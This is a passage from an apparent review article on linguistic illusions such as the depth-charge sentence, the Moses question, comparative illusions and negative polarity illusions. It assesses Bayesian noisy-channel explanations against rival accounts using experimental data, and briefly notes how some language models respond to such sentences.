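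But plausibility can't be the whole explanation. "Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored" is also only one word away from a sensible sentence, and people rated it lowest of the four.

Some linguists deny that there is an illusion. They argue that "No X is too Y to Z" is a construction with its own meaning, which speakers learn as they learn an idiom, and that in this construction "too trivial to be ignored" means "so trivial that people ignore it". They point out that such sentences appear regularly in real text. Zhang and colleagues reply that real text also contains mistakes, and that nobody has shown that "too … to" has this meaning in sentences without "no".

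Hohaus and Bade, in *When Maximality Is Not Maximally Informative*, try to derive the usual reading from general rules instead. They start from sentences such as "I have more flour than is sufficient to bake this cake". If one pound is sufficient, any larger amount is also sufficient, so there is no largest sufficient amount to compare with. The sentence must therefore mean that I have more than the smallest sufficient amount. Hohaus and Bade argue that "too" likewise picks out whichever threshold is informative. For head injuries, this is the severity at which treatment becomes necessary, and the sentence means that no head injury falls below it.

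They cite a nonsense sentence from Wason and Reich, "No wug is too dax to be zonged", which people seem able to read either way. That fits their theory, in which the grammar leaves both readings open until the reader knows what the words mean. But people might also read it either way because they can't work out the grammar without help from the meaning. "Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored" is harder for the theory to explain. If "too" works as they say, this sentence should be able to mean that some head injuries are minor enough to ignore, which makes reasonable sense, yet people rated it the worst.

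### A slip in place of "so trivial as to be ignored"

Under the noisy-channel account, the sentence is a mistake by the writer. Zhang and colleagues propose that readers infer the sensible sentence "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored". The writer could have confused "so … as to" with "too … to", since the two phrases fit into the same place in a sentence and sound alike. The writer could also have written "ignored" instead of its opposite, "treated".

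In one study, 43 people rated from 1 to 7 how likely someone speaking quickly would be to say one sentence when they meant another. Saying "too … to" instead of "so … as to" averaged 5.24, the reverse slip averaged 4.52, and saying "ignored" instead of "treated" in the "too" sentence averaged 4.40. Another 47 people answered questions about what such sentences meant. They gave more non-literal answers for depth-charge sentences than for sentences such as "No head injury is so trivial as to be treated", which would result from the reverse slip.

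The researchers also multiplied the plausibility of each intended meaning by the rating of the slip. The product correlated modestly with the rate of non-literal answers (0.38), in the predicted direction.

The ratings of slips may partly measure the illusion. Someone who thinks the depth-charge sentence means that we should treat all head injuries will naturally rate it as something a speaker who meant that would be likely to say. The researchers checked that people understood the intended sentence, but not that they understood the one produced by the slip.

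The model also leaves out how common each construction is. In a large collection of American English, "too … to" appeared 8,828 times and "so … as to" 500 times. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that speakers will replace the rare construction with the common one. But readers should also be less inclined to infer a rare construction. The frequencies disfavour repairing the depth-charge sentence by about 18 to 1 and favour repairing the reverse sentence by the same ratio. To explain why people repaired the depth-charge sentence more often, the slip from "so" to "too" would have to be over 300 times as likely as the reverse, all else being equal. The counts cover all uses of the two constructions, so the true figure for sentences with "no" may be quite different, but nobody has shown that the likelihoods of the two slips differ by anything close to this much.

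In the sentence-completion task, people who wrote "ignore" after "No head injury is too trivial to" can't have said "too" by mistake for "so", because the prompt already included "too". They may have picked the wrong verb, which people in the rating experiment thought less likely, or they may have misunderstood "too … to".

Zhang and colleagues tried and failed to explain the illusion by a missing "not". On this account, readers assume the writer meant "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored" and dropped the "not". Readers usually find a dropped word more believable than an added one, so they should repair the depth-charge sentence more often than "No head injury is too trivial to not be treated", which has one "not" too many. In a test with 56 people, the difference tended to go the other way.

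The same experiment produced a more serious problem for the account. People misread about a quarter of sentences like "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored", even though the literal meaning is sensible. A reader looking for the most plausible meaning had no reason to depart from it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readers expect so many negatives so rarely that they infer some other sentence, but they accept that their account doesn't explain the role of negation. It seems at least as likely that readers were simply confused.

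### Why readers don't notice the error

If readers work out that the writer meant something else, they should be able to say that the sentence contains an error. Paape (2024), in *How do linguistic illusions arise?*, used this to separate inference from superficial reading. 355 people read several kinds of faulty sentence and judged whether they understood each one and whether it was correct. The instructions warned them that people often make mistakes. Readers who repaired a sentence and readers who read it superficially should both say they understand it, but only those who repaired it should say it is incorrect.

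For sentences like the one about the candle, "understood but incorrect" was the more common of these two answers, so readers looking for errors often notice the error in such sentences. For depth-charge sentences such as "No test is too difficult to fail", over 75% of answers were "understood and correct". People accepted them almost as often as the sensible "No test is so difficult that she would fail it".

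This result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' ratings, in which depth-charge sentences scored over a point lower than sensible ones. The difference may come from the comparison sentences, which were simple and began with "some" in Zhang and colleagues' study, but began with "no" and were nearly as complicated as the depth-charge sentences in Paape's. Zhang and colleagues also asked for ratings on a scale, where people can express slight unease that they can't when choosing between "correct" and "incorrect".

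A defender of inference can reply that readers correct the sentence without being aware of it. This is reasonable, since Huang and Staub's readers often overlooked errors in small words with no sign of trouble in their eye movements. Paape compared a model in which conscious inference and superficial reading race each other with one that allowed unconscious inference, and the race model predicted the answers better. But that comparison pooled all the kinds of sentence, so it provides little evidence about depth charges in particular.

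A better argument against unconscious correction is that the illusion often persists when people reread the sentence. Someone who has skipped a repeated "the" sees it as soon as another person points to it. But people who reread the head-injury sentence, and can read every word correctly, often still can't see what is wrong, so their difficulty must lie in working out the meaning.

Paape's 2023 experiments support this. The illusion was weaker when German readers met the odd phrase first, in sentences that translate literally as "Too unimportant to be left out is surely no detail". The intended meaning is the same in both orders, so its plausibility can't explain the difference. Readers are apparently more likely to notice that "too unimportant to be left out" is odd if they reach it before "no". Other experiments showed that readers could not consistently turn the meaning they had understood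 into its opposite. Someone who had inferred a definite sentence, such as "No detail is so unimportant as to be left out", should have been able to.

Paape concludes that the illusion is partly a processing "bug" and partly a useful "feature" of communication. One way to combine the two is to put the noise in the reader's own calculation. Suppose readers work out the literal meaning of such a sentence correctly only 60% of the time and otherwise get the opposite, and suppose that the sensible meaning has a prior of 0.99. Even when their calculation gives the absurd meaning, its probability is only

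0.01 × 0.6 / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 1.5%

so they should trust what they know about head injuries. Readers who got the calculation right 90% of the time should still give the absurd meaning only 8%, which might be why better working memory made no detectable difference. On this account, preferring the sensible meaning is a good inference, but readers need it only because they are bad at combining "no", "too" and "ignored". The missile sentence causes no trouble because the literal meaning and the plausible one agree.

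### Moses, Goliath and Nixon

Erickson and Mattson described the Moses illusion in 1981. They found that people rarely fall for the question when the false name is "Nixon". Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, whereas Nixon was an American president. Other questions produce the same illusion, such as "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?"

Ignorance of the facts, such as who built the ark, explains very little of the illusion. To rule it out, Erickson and Mattson checked what people knew and left out any question for which a person didn't know the right name. In a more recent study by Speckmann and Unkelbach, 200 people answered 40 trivia questions and then took a test of the relevant facts. They fell for 54% of the distorted questions, and for 52% when the researchers excluded cases in which a person didn't know the fact.

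According to Park and Reder's theory of partial matching, people compare the question with their memory of the story and accept it if the overlap is large enough. They check each word only if the overlap is too small. For example, suppose the memory has ten features. Six are about the ark and the animals, and four are about the man, who is male, biblical, chosen by God and the builder of the ark. A question about Moses matches nine of the ten, one about Goliath eight and one about Nixon seven. Someone who accepts a question with eight or more matches will notice that Nixon is the wrong name but miss the error with Moses or Goliath, while someone who requires nine will also notice the error with Goliath.

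The theory fits several other findings. People notice the false word more often when the sentence emphasizes it or when they know the subject well, and less often when they have to remember something else at the same time. People with better working memory are better at detecting it, whereas Paape and colleagues found no such advantage for depth-charge sentences. This suggests that people could notice the error in the Moses question if they checked it, but that careful checking is often not enough for the head-injury sentence.

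### Quick answers and second thoughts

Psychologists often describe the Moses illusion as a fast, intuitive mistake that only slower thinking can correct. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested this by asking for two answers to each question. One hundred people answered 20 trivia questions, half of them distorted. They had five seconds to give a first answer while also remembering the positions of four crosses in a grid, which made careful thought difficult. They then saw the question again and answered with no time limit. The options always included "This question can't be answered in this form".

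In a second experiment, another 100 people had only four seconds and a harder pattern to remember. The third experiment, with 200 people, used separate sets of questions for quick and careful answers, and compared false names similar to the correct one, such as Moses, with less similar ones, such as Goliath.

| Experiment | Distorted questions answered correctly, quickly | Distorted questions answered correctly, with time to think |
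|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 34.4% |
| 3, similar names | 13.5% | 30.1% |
| 3, less similar names | 28.9% | 47.2% |

Most people fell for the illusion even with unlimited time, although they answered about 90% of the undistorted questions correctly. But those who avoided it sometimes did so without needing to think. When people's final answer was right, their first answer had already been right 46% of the time on average in the first experiment and 28% in the second.

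Some of these quick successes were probably guesses. Each question had an ordinary wrong answer, such as "three" for the number of animals, which someone would choose only by guessing or from ignorance. In the first experiment, people chose it at the first attempt for about 4% of the distorted questions, so guessing can't explain much of the 20% they got right. In the second, they chose it for about 8% and got about 13% right, so more than half of the successes could have been lucky guesses. The first experiment is therefore the best evidence that people can spot the false name without deliberating.

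People also rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. In the first experiment, confidence in their first answers averaged 90% when they got an undistorted question right and 72% when they got a distorted question wrong. The other two experiments showed similar drops. Beucler and colleagues conclude that many people who answer "two" have some sense that the question is wrong. They propose that the question brings both "two" and "Noah" to mind, and that whichever is stronger decides the answer.

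But most of this doubt came from people who later corrected themselves. Among those who gave a wrong answer both times, confidence fell only slightly, and in the first experiment the drop was no longer statistically significant once "don't know" answers were excluded. The proposed competition also implies that people who fall for Goliath should feel more doubt than people who fall for Moses, because "Noah" should come to mind more strongly for them. In the third experiment, however, the two groups were almost equally confident, at 73% and 74%.

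### Answering the question the speaker meant

In conversation, "two" may be the most helpful answer. Someone who asks about Moses and the ark almost certainly means Noah and wants to know a number. A Bayesian version of this charitable reading is easy to sketch. Suppose that one such question in 10,000 is a trick, that a trickster would choose the name Moses half the time, and that an honest speaker says "Moses" instead of "Noah" once in 1,000 times. The odds that the speaker has made a slip are then

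0.9999 × 0.001 to 0.0001 × 0.5

or about 20 to 1. The account also explains why Nixon gives the question away, since people confuse similar names more often than dissimilar ones.

It works much less well in the laboratory. Half of the questions in the first experiment were distorted, which would change the odds to about 500 to 1 in favour of a trick. Nobody told the participants that the proportion was so high, but the instructions warned them that some questions were impossible to answer and gave an example about the oldest son of Barack Obama, who has no sons. A charitable listener who noticed the false name would have had no reason to avoid the option that the question couldn't be answered. Yet even with unlimited time, participants got 64% of the distorted questions wrong.

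People in that experiment were also overconfident. When they chose the answer that would be right for the undistorted question, they were correct less than 60% of the time at the first attempt, because so many of the questions were distorted. An observer with the right prior for this experiment would have been much less sure.

The Moses question is a better case for the failure view than the head-injury sentence. The question is simple, and the people who fall for it generally know the right name and have enough time to check. The best defence of their error is that checking every name isn't worth the effort. Under Anderson's rule for memory, which is to stop searching once the expected gain is less than the effort required, people normally shouldn't check, because false names are rare in ordinary questions. In an experiment where half the questions are distorted, they should check nearly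 every time, but they can't learn how common false names are if they don't notice them. Telling them after each answer whether they had missed one would let them learn this. If they still missed most of the false names, despite having time and a reason to look, it would be hard to defend their failure to check as a sensible way to save effort.

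## Ungrammatical sentences that sound acceptable

A careful reader can work out the literal meaning of the head-injury sentence and the Moses question because both are grammatical, but "More people have been to Russia than I have" has no literal meaning. Many English speakers accept it at first and notice a problem only when they try to explain it. The linguist Mario Montalbetti drew attention to the sentence in 1984, and the effect is now called the comparative illusion. Some linguists call such sentences Escher sentences, after M. C. Escher's picture of an endless staircase. They are a better counterpart to the impossible triangle than Gregory's "dark haired blonde", because each half makes sense and the problem comes only from joining them.

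### A comparison with nothing on one side

"More people have been to Russia than elephants have" compares the answers to two questions, "How many people have been to Russia?" and "How many elephants have been to Russia?" For the illusory sentence, "More people have been to Russia than I have", the second question would have to be "How many I have been to Russia?", which isn't English and has no answer. "Than the elephant has" and "than the elephants have" fail for the same reason. The second half of such a comparison needs a plural noun without "the".

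Readers get little warning that "More people have been to Russia than I have" is ungrammatical. Up to "I", the sentence could still continue with "expected", and "than I have" would be a fine ending for a sentence that began "People have been to Russia more". In 2001 Townsend and Bever suggested that readers first match a sentence against familiar patterns and analyse it properly only later. Each half of the illusory sentence would match a familiar pattern.

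In *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion*, Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues (2018) tested this idea against three others. The first was that readers miss the clash because the sentence leaves out the second "been to Russia". The second was that they read "more" as "additional", and so understand the sentence as "I'm not the only person who has been to Russia". The third was that they count trips instead of people.

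English speakers can often use a noun phrase to count events. "Five million people ride the metro each week" can be true if far fewer people make five million journeys between them. Comparisons work the same way. Suppose 10 sailboats each pass through a lock 10 times and 5 barges each pass through it 50 times. "More sailboats passed through the lock than barges did" is true if we count boats (10 against 5) but false if we count passages (100 against 250). Someone who counts trips can make sense of the Russia sentence as meaning that people have been there more often than I have.

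If readers count events, the illusion should weaken when the sentence describes something each person can do only once, as in "More girls graduated from high school than the boy did". Wellwood and colleagues asked 64 people to rate sentences from 1 to 7. Illusory sentences about repeatable events, such as eating pizza, averaged 3.62, and those about one-off events averaged 3.03. For ordinary comparisons, which had "boys" instead of "the boy", the average fell only from 5.94 to 5.70.

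The other explanations fit the results less well. Changing "more" to "fewer" should have ruled out the "additional" reading and spoiled the match with familiar patterns, because nobody says "People have been to Russia fewer than I have". But it lowered ratings by about 0.2 for both illusory and ordinary sentences. Giving the second half its own verb phrase, as in "than the boy ate yogurt", didn't weaken the illusion in particular either.

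In a second experiment, with 24 students, "than the boys did" averaged 5.26 and "than the boy did" 4.08. Wellwood and colleagues expected this, because several boys can account for several graduations. But "than the boys did" is also one word away from the grammatical "than boys did", and readers easily overlook small words. Sentences with a singular subject and a one-off event still averaged 3.92, close to the middle of the scale, even though there is almost nothing to count. Wellwood and colleagues suggest that readers can imagine someone graduating more than once, but something else may be making these sentences sound better than they should.

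The illusion was also less reliable than its reputation suggests. In the first experiment, people judged sentences very similar to the classic one to be completely acceptable nearly as often as completely unacceptable.

According to Wellwood and colleagues, readers do analyse the sentence, and they use the grammar correctly for most of it. The first half can legitimately be understood as counting trips. Readers go wrong by keeping that interpretation without checking it against the second half, which doesn't allow it.

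In *Evidence for online repair of Escher sentences*, O'Connor, Pancheva and Kaiser looked for signs of that analysis in reading times. Readers pressed a key to reveal each word of sentences such as "More judges vacationed in Florida than the lawyer did", followed by a reason for going there. Superficial readers should have read "did" as quickly as in a sentence with "lawyers". Instead, readers slowed down, which O'Connor and colleagues attribute to switching from counting people to counting events. They point out that a slowdown rules out superficial reading only if it also occurs when people are fooled. Otherwise, some readers may be noticing the problem while others skim past it, which the wide spread of ratings makes plausible.

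### What the speaker might have meant

The noisy-channel account treats the reader's mistake as a reasonable guess that the speaker meant "People have been to Russia more than I have" and put "more" in the wrong place. The prior would explain why one-off events weaken the illusion, since hardly anyone would want to say that other people have graduated from high school more often than they themselves have.

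Zhang, Kauf and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative illusions are evidence of rational inference in language comprehension*, tested this in four experiments. In the first, people rated sentences ending in "than I have" almost as highly as acceptable ones such as "Many people have been to Russia more than I have". In the second, people put the illusory sentences into their own words, which produced three common interpretations:

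- People have been to Russia more than I have.
- More people have been to Russia than just me.
- More people have been to Russia, but I haven't.

A third group chose which of the three they thought was most probable, picking the first most often and the last least often. A fourth group rated how likely someone would be to say the illusory sentence if they meant each of the three, and their ratings followed the same order.

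The account predicts this agreement, but two random rankings of three items would agree one time in six. The ratings of slips may also reflect the illusion itself, as they may have for the head-injury sentence. And the study didn't estimate the priors, so its conclusion depends on the assumption that they don't differ enough to change the order.

In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) tried to supply the missing numbers. They first collected ratings from 494 people for sentences with four different endings. The table shows how far sentences with each ending fell below a similar acceptable sentence, in standard deviations of the scale that the statistical model assumes underlies the ratings.

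| Ending of "More students have been to Russia …" | Drop in acceptability |
|---|---|
| than I have | about 0 |
| than we have | 0.3 |
| than the teachers have | 0.9 |
| than the teacher has | 2.7 |

Another 199 people made as few changes as possible to turn the illusory sentences into natural, meaningful ones. Of their 5,970 corrections, 4,965 had a clear and sensible meaning. For every type of ending, at least half of all corrections compared how often things happened, and the next most common kind compared numbers of people. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they included a reminder that "more" can apply to either.

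For each sensible correction, Zhang, Wang and Shain then calculated

posterior ≈ P(correction) × e^(−number of edits) / P(illusory sentence)

The researchers computed both sentence probabilities with two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. The middle term is the likelihood of the error. Each word added, removed or replaced divides this likelihood by about 2.7, so it is 0.37 for one edit, 0.14 for two and 0.05 for three.

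This explains why "the teachers" produces a stronger illusion than "the teacher". One edit, removing "the", turns "than the teachers have" into "than teachers have". The singular version needs three edits because "teacher" and "has" must change too, so the error is about seven times less likely. Across the 120 illusory sentences, those that needed more editing on average also fell further below their acceptable counterparts, with a correlation of 0.49.

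The average posterior of a sentence's corrections also helped to predict its ratings, even after the researchers controlled for the sentence's own probability, its counterpart's acceptability and when it appeared in the experiment. When the average posterior was one standard deviation higher, acceptability was about 0.3 higher. This is useful evidence because the model predicted how strong the illusion would be, not merely that it would occur. The result held for both language models and for the ratings that Zhang, Kauf and colleagues had collected earlier. However, the statistical model allowed for differences between people but not for unexplained differences between sentences. Because the 9,880 ratings cover only 120 sentences, the result may be less secure than the number of ratings suggests.

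The model explains the difference between pronouns and full nouns less convincingly. Moving "more" repairs either kind of sentence in two edits, so the shortest repair doesn't explain why "than the teacher has" produces a much weaker illusion than "than I have". The comparison sentences also differed. "Many students have been to Russia more than I have" is rather clumsy, and people rated it lower than "More students have been to Russia than teachers have", so illusory sentences ending in a pronoun were compared with a lower baseline. Zhang, Wang and Shain acknowledge that the edit distances predict higher ratings for pronouns than for nouns, but that the ratings don't show this. In Wellwood and colleagues' second experiment, which used the same kind of comparison sentence throughout, "than the boys did" scored higher than "than I did".

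Another odd result is that the average posterior predicted ratings better than the highest one. If a sentence has one excellent repair, thinking of several poor ones lowers the average without making it any less likely that the speaker meant something sensible. Zhang, Wang and Shain suspect that their crude measure of error partly explains this. The measure favoured repairs such as "More novelists have loved alcohol more than the movie stars have", which adds only one word but which people rarely suggested.

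The illusory sentences also sounded slightly worse as the experiment went on, perhaps because people were learning to spot the problem. One might expect the opposite from a noisy-channel reader. Gibson and colleagues' participants became more willing to assume a slip after seeing more faulty sentences, so if acceptability depends on how easily a reader can assume a slip, the illusory sentences should have sounded better over time.

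Zhang, Wang and Shain accept that superficial strategies may be part of how readers, "perhaps inadvertently", approximate the Bayesian answer. They still think the two theories give different causes for the illusion. In good-enough processing, it arises because readers want to save effort, whereas in their theory it arises because a sensible meaning is highly probable, whatever the effort involved. But if readers reach the Bayesian answer by taking shortcuts, both causes could contribute. The ratings depend on how close a sentence is to a sensible one, but they would also do so if readers matched sentences only roughly.

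### "Ever" without a suitable negative

Words such as "ever" and "any" usually need a negative or something similar, such as "if". "No student has ever been to Antarctica" is fine, but "The student has ever been to Antarctica" is not. Linguists call these words negative polarity items. The negative must also be in the right place, as two sentences shortened from Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, show:

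- No authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment.
- The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment.

In the first sentence, "no" applies to the authors and therefore to the whole statement about what they have received, but in the second it applies only to the critics. Without the clause about the critics, the second sentence would read "The authors have ever received acknowledgment", which is plainly ungrammatical.

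Readers who have to judge the second sentence quickly still accept it more often than the same sentence with "the critics", and they spend less time on "ever". This negative polarity illusion is usually short-lived. *What could go wrong?*, a dissertation on linguistic illusions, describes it as arising "at least in early stages of processing", and in a 2016 study by Parker and Phillips it disappeared when people had as long as they liked to judge the sentences. The comparative illusion, by contrast, persists in untimed tests.

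One explanation, which Vasishth and colleagues proposed in 2008, is that readers retrieve the wrong word from memory. On reaching "ever", they search for a word that is negative and in a position to apply to the main clause. "No" is negative but in the wrong position, and sometimes a partial match is enough for readers to retrieve it. On this account, readers have stored the sentence correctly and go wrong only when they search it. Park and Reder explain the Moses illusion in much the same way.

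Two findings count against the retrieval theory. First, "not" should also produce partial matches because it is negative too, but people aren't fooled by "The authors that some critics did not recommend have ever received acknowledgment". Second, the illusion vanished when Parker and Phillips put "ever" further from the negative, in sentences like "The journalists that no editors recommended thought that the readers would ever understand". Zhang and Gibson report that the retrieval model failed to simulate this second finding.

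Another theory is that readers infer a contrast. Mentioning authors that no critics recommended may suggest that other authors, whom some critics did recommend, have not ever received acknowledgment, and this implied statement has a negative in the right place for "ever". But "did not recommend" should suggest a similar contrast, so this theory also wrongly predicts an illusion with "not". Under a third proposal, which avoids that problem, readers mentally move the whole clause about the critics to the front of the sentence, where "no" could apply to "ever". Zhang and Gibson object that nobody has shown readers do this with other sentences.

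### Predicting words from an imperfect memory

Zhang and Gibson propose instead that readers store the sentence badly in the first place. They start from lossy-context surprisal, a theory that Futrell, Gibson and Levy published in 2020. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, as −log₂ of its probability. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10. Words with higher surprisal are generally harder to read. Earlier versions of the theory calculated the probability as if the reader remembered every word so far, but the 2020 version allows for forgetting.

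1. The reader keeps an incomplete memory of the words so far. Short, common words are the most likely to drop out.
2. The reader considers which beginnings could have left that memory, and gives more weight to those that are common in the language.
3. Each possible beginning makes some next words more probable than others. The reader averages these predictions, weighted by how probable each beginning is.
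4. The surprisal of the word that actually comes next depends on this average.

Suppose that "ever" has a probability of 0.0001 after "The authors that no critics recommended have" and 0.05 after "No authors that the critics recommended have". For a reader who remembers the first beginning perfectly, "ever" has a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Now suppose that the reader gives a 10% probability to the second beginning, with "the" and "no" swapped. The average is

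0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00509

and the surprisal falls to 7.6 bits. A small doubt about two short words removes much of the surprise.

The theory first helped explain a different illusion. "The apartment that the maid who the cleaning service sent over was well-decorated" lacks a verb for what the maid did to the apartment. People often find it as acceptable as the complete version, which has "cleaned" after "over". If they misremember the first "that" as "of", they get "The apartment of the maid who the cleaning service sent over was well-decorated", which needs no further verb. The explanation may not cover every such case. *When missing NPs make double center-embedding sentences acceptable* reports a similar illusion in Mandarin, where a noun is missing instead of a verb, and finds that people interpret the sentences in ways that this kind of memory error doesn't predict.

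The theory explains why "not" doesn't fool people in the "ever" sentences. "The" and "no" can trade places because both introduce a noun, but "the" and "not" can't. The theory also explains why time pressure strengthens the illusion, if people who read in a hurry store the words less accurately. For Parker and Phillips's longer sentences, Zhang and Gibson suggest that readers have forgotten the negative altogether by the time they reach "ever". That makes the theory rather flexible, because poor memory strengthens the illusion in one case and removes it in the other. Someone would have to work out in advance how much forgetting makes readers swap the two words and how much makes them lose the negative.

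### Few, many and most

Zhang and Gibson made a new prediction based on people's tendency to confuse similar items in memory. The illusion should be stronger when the two words that might trade places are more alike. They used three computer models of word meaning to measure the words' similarity by how similar their usual contexts are. On a scale where 1 means identical, "few" and "many" scored 0.83, "few" and "most" 0.72, and "no" and "the" 0.52.

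They then ran six experiments with about 50 people each and no time limit. Each compared the classic sentence with a new one, such as "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment". They counted it as an illusion when people rated such a sentence higher than one with no negative word, such as "Many authors that many critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment". The table gives the difference in ratings, measured in standard deviations of the underlying scale.

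| Words before "authors" and "critics" | Size of illusion | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| many, few | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| most, few | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| all, few | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| the, few | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.35 |
| all, no | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| many, no | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.25 |

Only the first two pairs gave a clear illusion. The illusion was fairly large with "many" and "few", since the correct sentence, "Few authors that many critics recommended have ever…", scored only 0.87 above the one with no negative. Creating a new illusion that persists even with unlimited time is a success for the theory, because nobody had reason to look for one in these sentences before.

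The overall pattern is less clear. Similarity and the size of the illusion had a correlation of 0.88, but across only seven pairs of words, and Zhang and Gibson rightly did no formal test. All four pairs with "few" produced larger illusions than both new pairs with "no", so something about "few" itself may matter, apart from its similarity to the other word. Varying similarity while keeping the same negative word would help separate these two effects. The four "few" pairs are a start, but their intervals overlap too much to rank them.

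The classic sentence produced no illusion in any of the six experiments, which agrees with Parker and Phillips's untimed result. But in three of the experiments, people rated the classic sentence reliably lower than the sentence with no negative. Misremembering can explain why an illusion disappears when people have more time, but not why it reverses. The study didn't calculate surprisal for any of its sentences or measure how common the swapped versions are. It is therefore better evidence that readers mix up similar words than that they rebuild the most probable sentence.

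Agreement errors present a similar choice between explanations. In "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the verb should agree with "key", but people often miss the error because of the plural "cabinets". They may retrieve "cabinets" when they reach "are" and search their memory for a plural subject, or they may misremember the subject as "keys". Misremembering the subject seems likely to make the correct "is" harder to read too, which generally doesn't happen, but a slightly uncertain memory can hide the error with little effect on "is". If readers think there is a 10% chance that the subject was plural, "is" loses only about a tenth of its probability, which raises its surprisal by 0.15 bits. If "are" has a probability of 0.0001 after a singular subject and 0.2 after a plural one, the same uncertainty cuts its surprisal from 13.3 bits to 5.6.

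Language models show some of these illusions too. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested four models, from BERT to GPT-3, and found that none consistently behaved like people, though they came closer with "ever" than with comparisons. More recently, *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans* (Cong and Rayz) had GPT-4o-mini rate comparative illusions. The model ranked them in the same order as people do but hardly distinguished them, with averages of 5.55 for ordinary comparisons, 5.50 for "than the Americans did" and 5.10 for "than the American did". In the models whose word probabilities the paper examined, "did" was less surprising after "the Americans" than in the ordinary comparison, which doesn't match how people rank the sentences. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote much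 longer reasoning about comparative illusions than about ordinary comparisons. For agreement errors, *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports a close match with people, including the lack of any effect in correct sentences.

### A good guess from a poor memory

Gibson and colleagues place the noise in what the writer produced, Levy in what the reader saw, and Zhang and Gibson in what the reader remembers. Bayes' rule works the same way in all three accounts, but a rational inference is not equally good at recovering what the writer meant. A reader who decides that the daughter received the candle has probably understood the writer better than one who takes the sentence literally. But mixing up "few" and "many" may take the reader further from the writer's meaning, because the writer could have chosen both words correctly and made a mistake only with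 "ever".

In the earlier example, the reader gives the swapped beginning a probability of 10% before reading "ever". "Ever" is 500 times as probable after that beginning as after the real one, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of a swap to 0.005 / 0.00509, or 98%. This inference is rational given what the reader remembers, but the memory failed, so the reader is wrong about which beginning is on the page.

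Whether memory should have been more accurate depends on the resources that would have required. Zhang and Gibson call the process resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited memory. Forgetting words that are easy to guess makes sense under such a limit, and this fits the sentence about the apartment, where "that" and "of" do similar jobs. It fits "no" and "few" less well. These words are much less predictable than "the", and losing track of them can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a process that made the best use of limited memory should be especially likely to retain them.

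The participants also had the whole sentence in front of them and unlimited time. They could have looked back at "few" and "many" instead of relying on memory, so limited memory can't fully excuse their mistake. To defend them as rational, we would have to add that looking back wasn't worth the effort. An experimenter could test whether memory is the problem by removing the sentence from the screen before people rate it, then asking which word came before "authors" and which before "critics". If Zhang and Gibson are right, the illusion should grow when the sentence disappears, and people who accept the sentence should often report the two words the wrong way round. Under the retrieval theory, people could be fooled and still remember both words correctly.

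## What the cases share, and which tests can tell the explanations apart

Researchers have offered or could easily sketch a Bayesian explanation for every illusion covered so far, but some of these explanations have much more support than others. In the table, "towards" means that what people perceive or understand shifts towards what the prior favours.

| Illusion | Source of the prior | Bias | Successful new prediction | Strongest rival |
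|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint patterns look slow | Assumed, then inferred from people's choices | Towards | None clear | Ratio of two speed mechanisms |
| Müller-Lyer lines | Laser scans | Towards | None clear | Blurred signals about position |
| Phantom lighthouse | Laser scans | Towards | Roughly where the phantom appears | Perspective |
| Shaded discs | Inferred from judgements | Towards | Training with touch also changes lightness judgements | Separate assumptions for separate tasks |
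| Hollow mask | Assumed | Towards | None clear | Too little weight on binocular disparity |
| Small object feels heavier | Assumed, or fitted to judgements | Away | Stronger in people who expect a larger difference | Formula combining weight and density |
| Candle sentence | Assumed from plausibility | Towards | Fewer literal answers among faulty sentences | Superficial reading or misreading |
| Head-injury sentence | Plausibility ratings | Towards | Modest link with rated slips | Confusion over the negatives |
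| Moses question | Not measured | Towards | None | Partial matching in memory |
| "More people have been to Russia than I have" | Language models | Towards | Strength varies with the probability of a repair | Counting events without checking |
| "Ever" without a suitable negative | Assumed from common usage | Towards | New illusion with "many" and "few" | Retrieving the wrong word |

Researchers explained the Müller-Lyer lines, the lighthouse and the perceived tilt of lines with priors measured in the physical world. They also measured everyday objects for the weight illusion, but the prior that fits people's judgements doesn't match those objects. In several other cases, they inferred the prior from the same judgements it was supposed to explain. Most of the successful predictions were about which way people's answers would move when researchers changed the lighting or the surrounding sentences.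 Only the lighthouse study predicted a number before collecting any data.

### The charge that Bayesian models can fit anything

Correctly predicting the direction of an illusion gives a theory little support if the theorist could have explained the opposite result just as well. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis argue that Bayesian modellers often could have, because they can adjust the prior, the likelihood or the penalty for errors after seeing the data.

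Bowers and Davis give the prior for slow motion as their example of a convenient prior. Weiss and colleagues admitted they had no direct evidence for it, and they improved their model's fit by adding an adjustable link between real and perceived contrast. Bowers and Davis also cite Stocker and Simoncelli's remark that a different prior could fit the reversal at high speeds. They add that a single prior for everything that moves seems a poor choice, since an approaching car and a leaf in the wind have different typical speeds.

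For likelihoods, they point to the Bayesian Reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognise printed words. Briefly seeing "talbe" helps people recognise "TABLE", but the first version of the model couldn't explain this because of how it represented letter order. Norris and colleagues then adopted another model's scheme for representing letter order, and later favoured a third.

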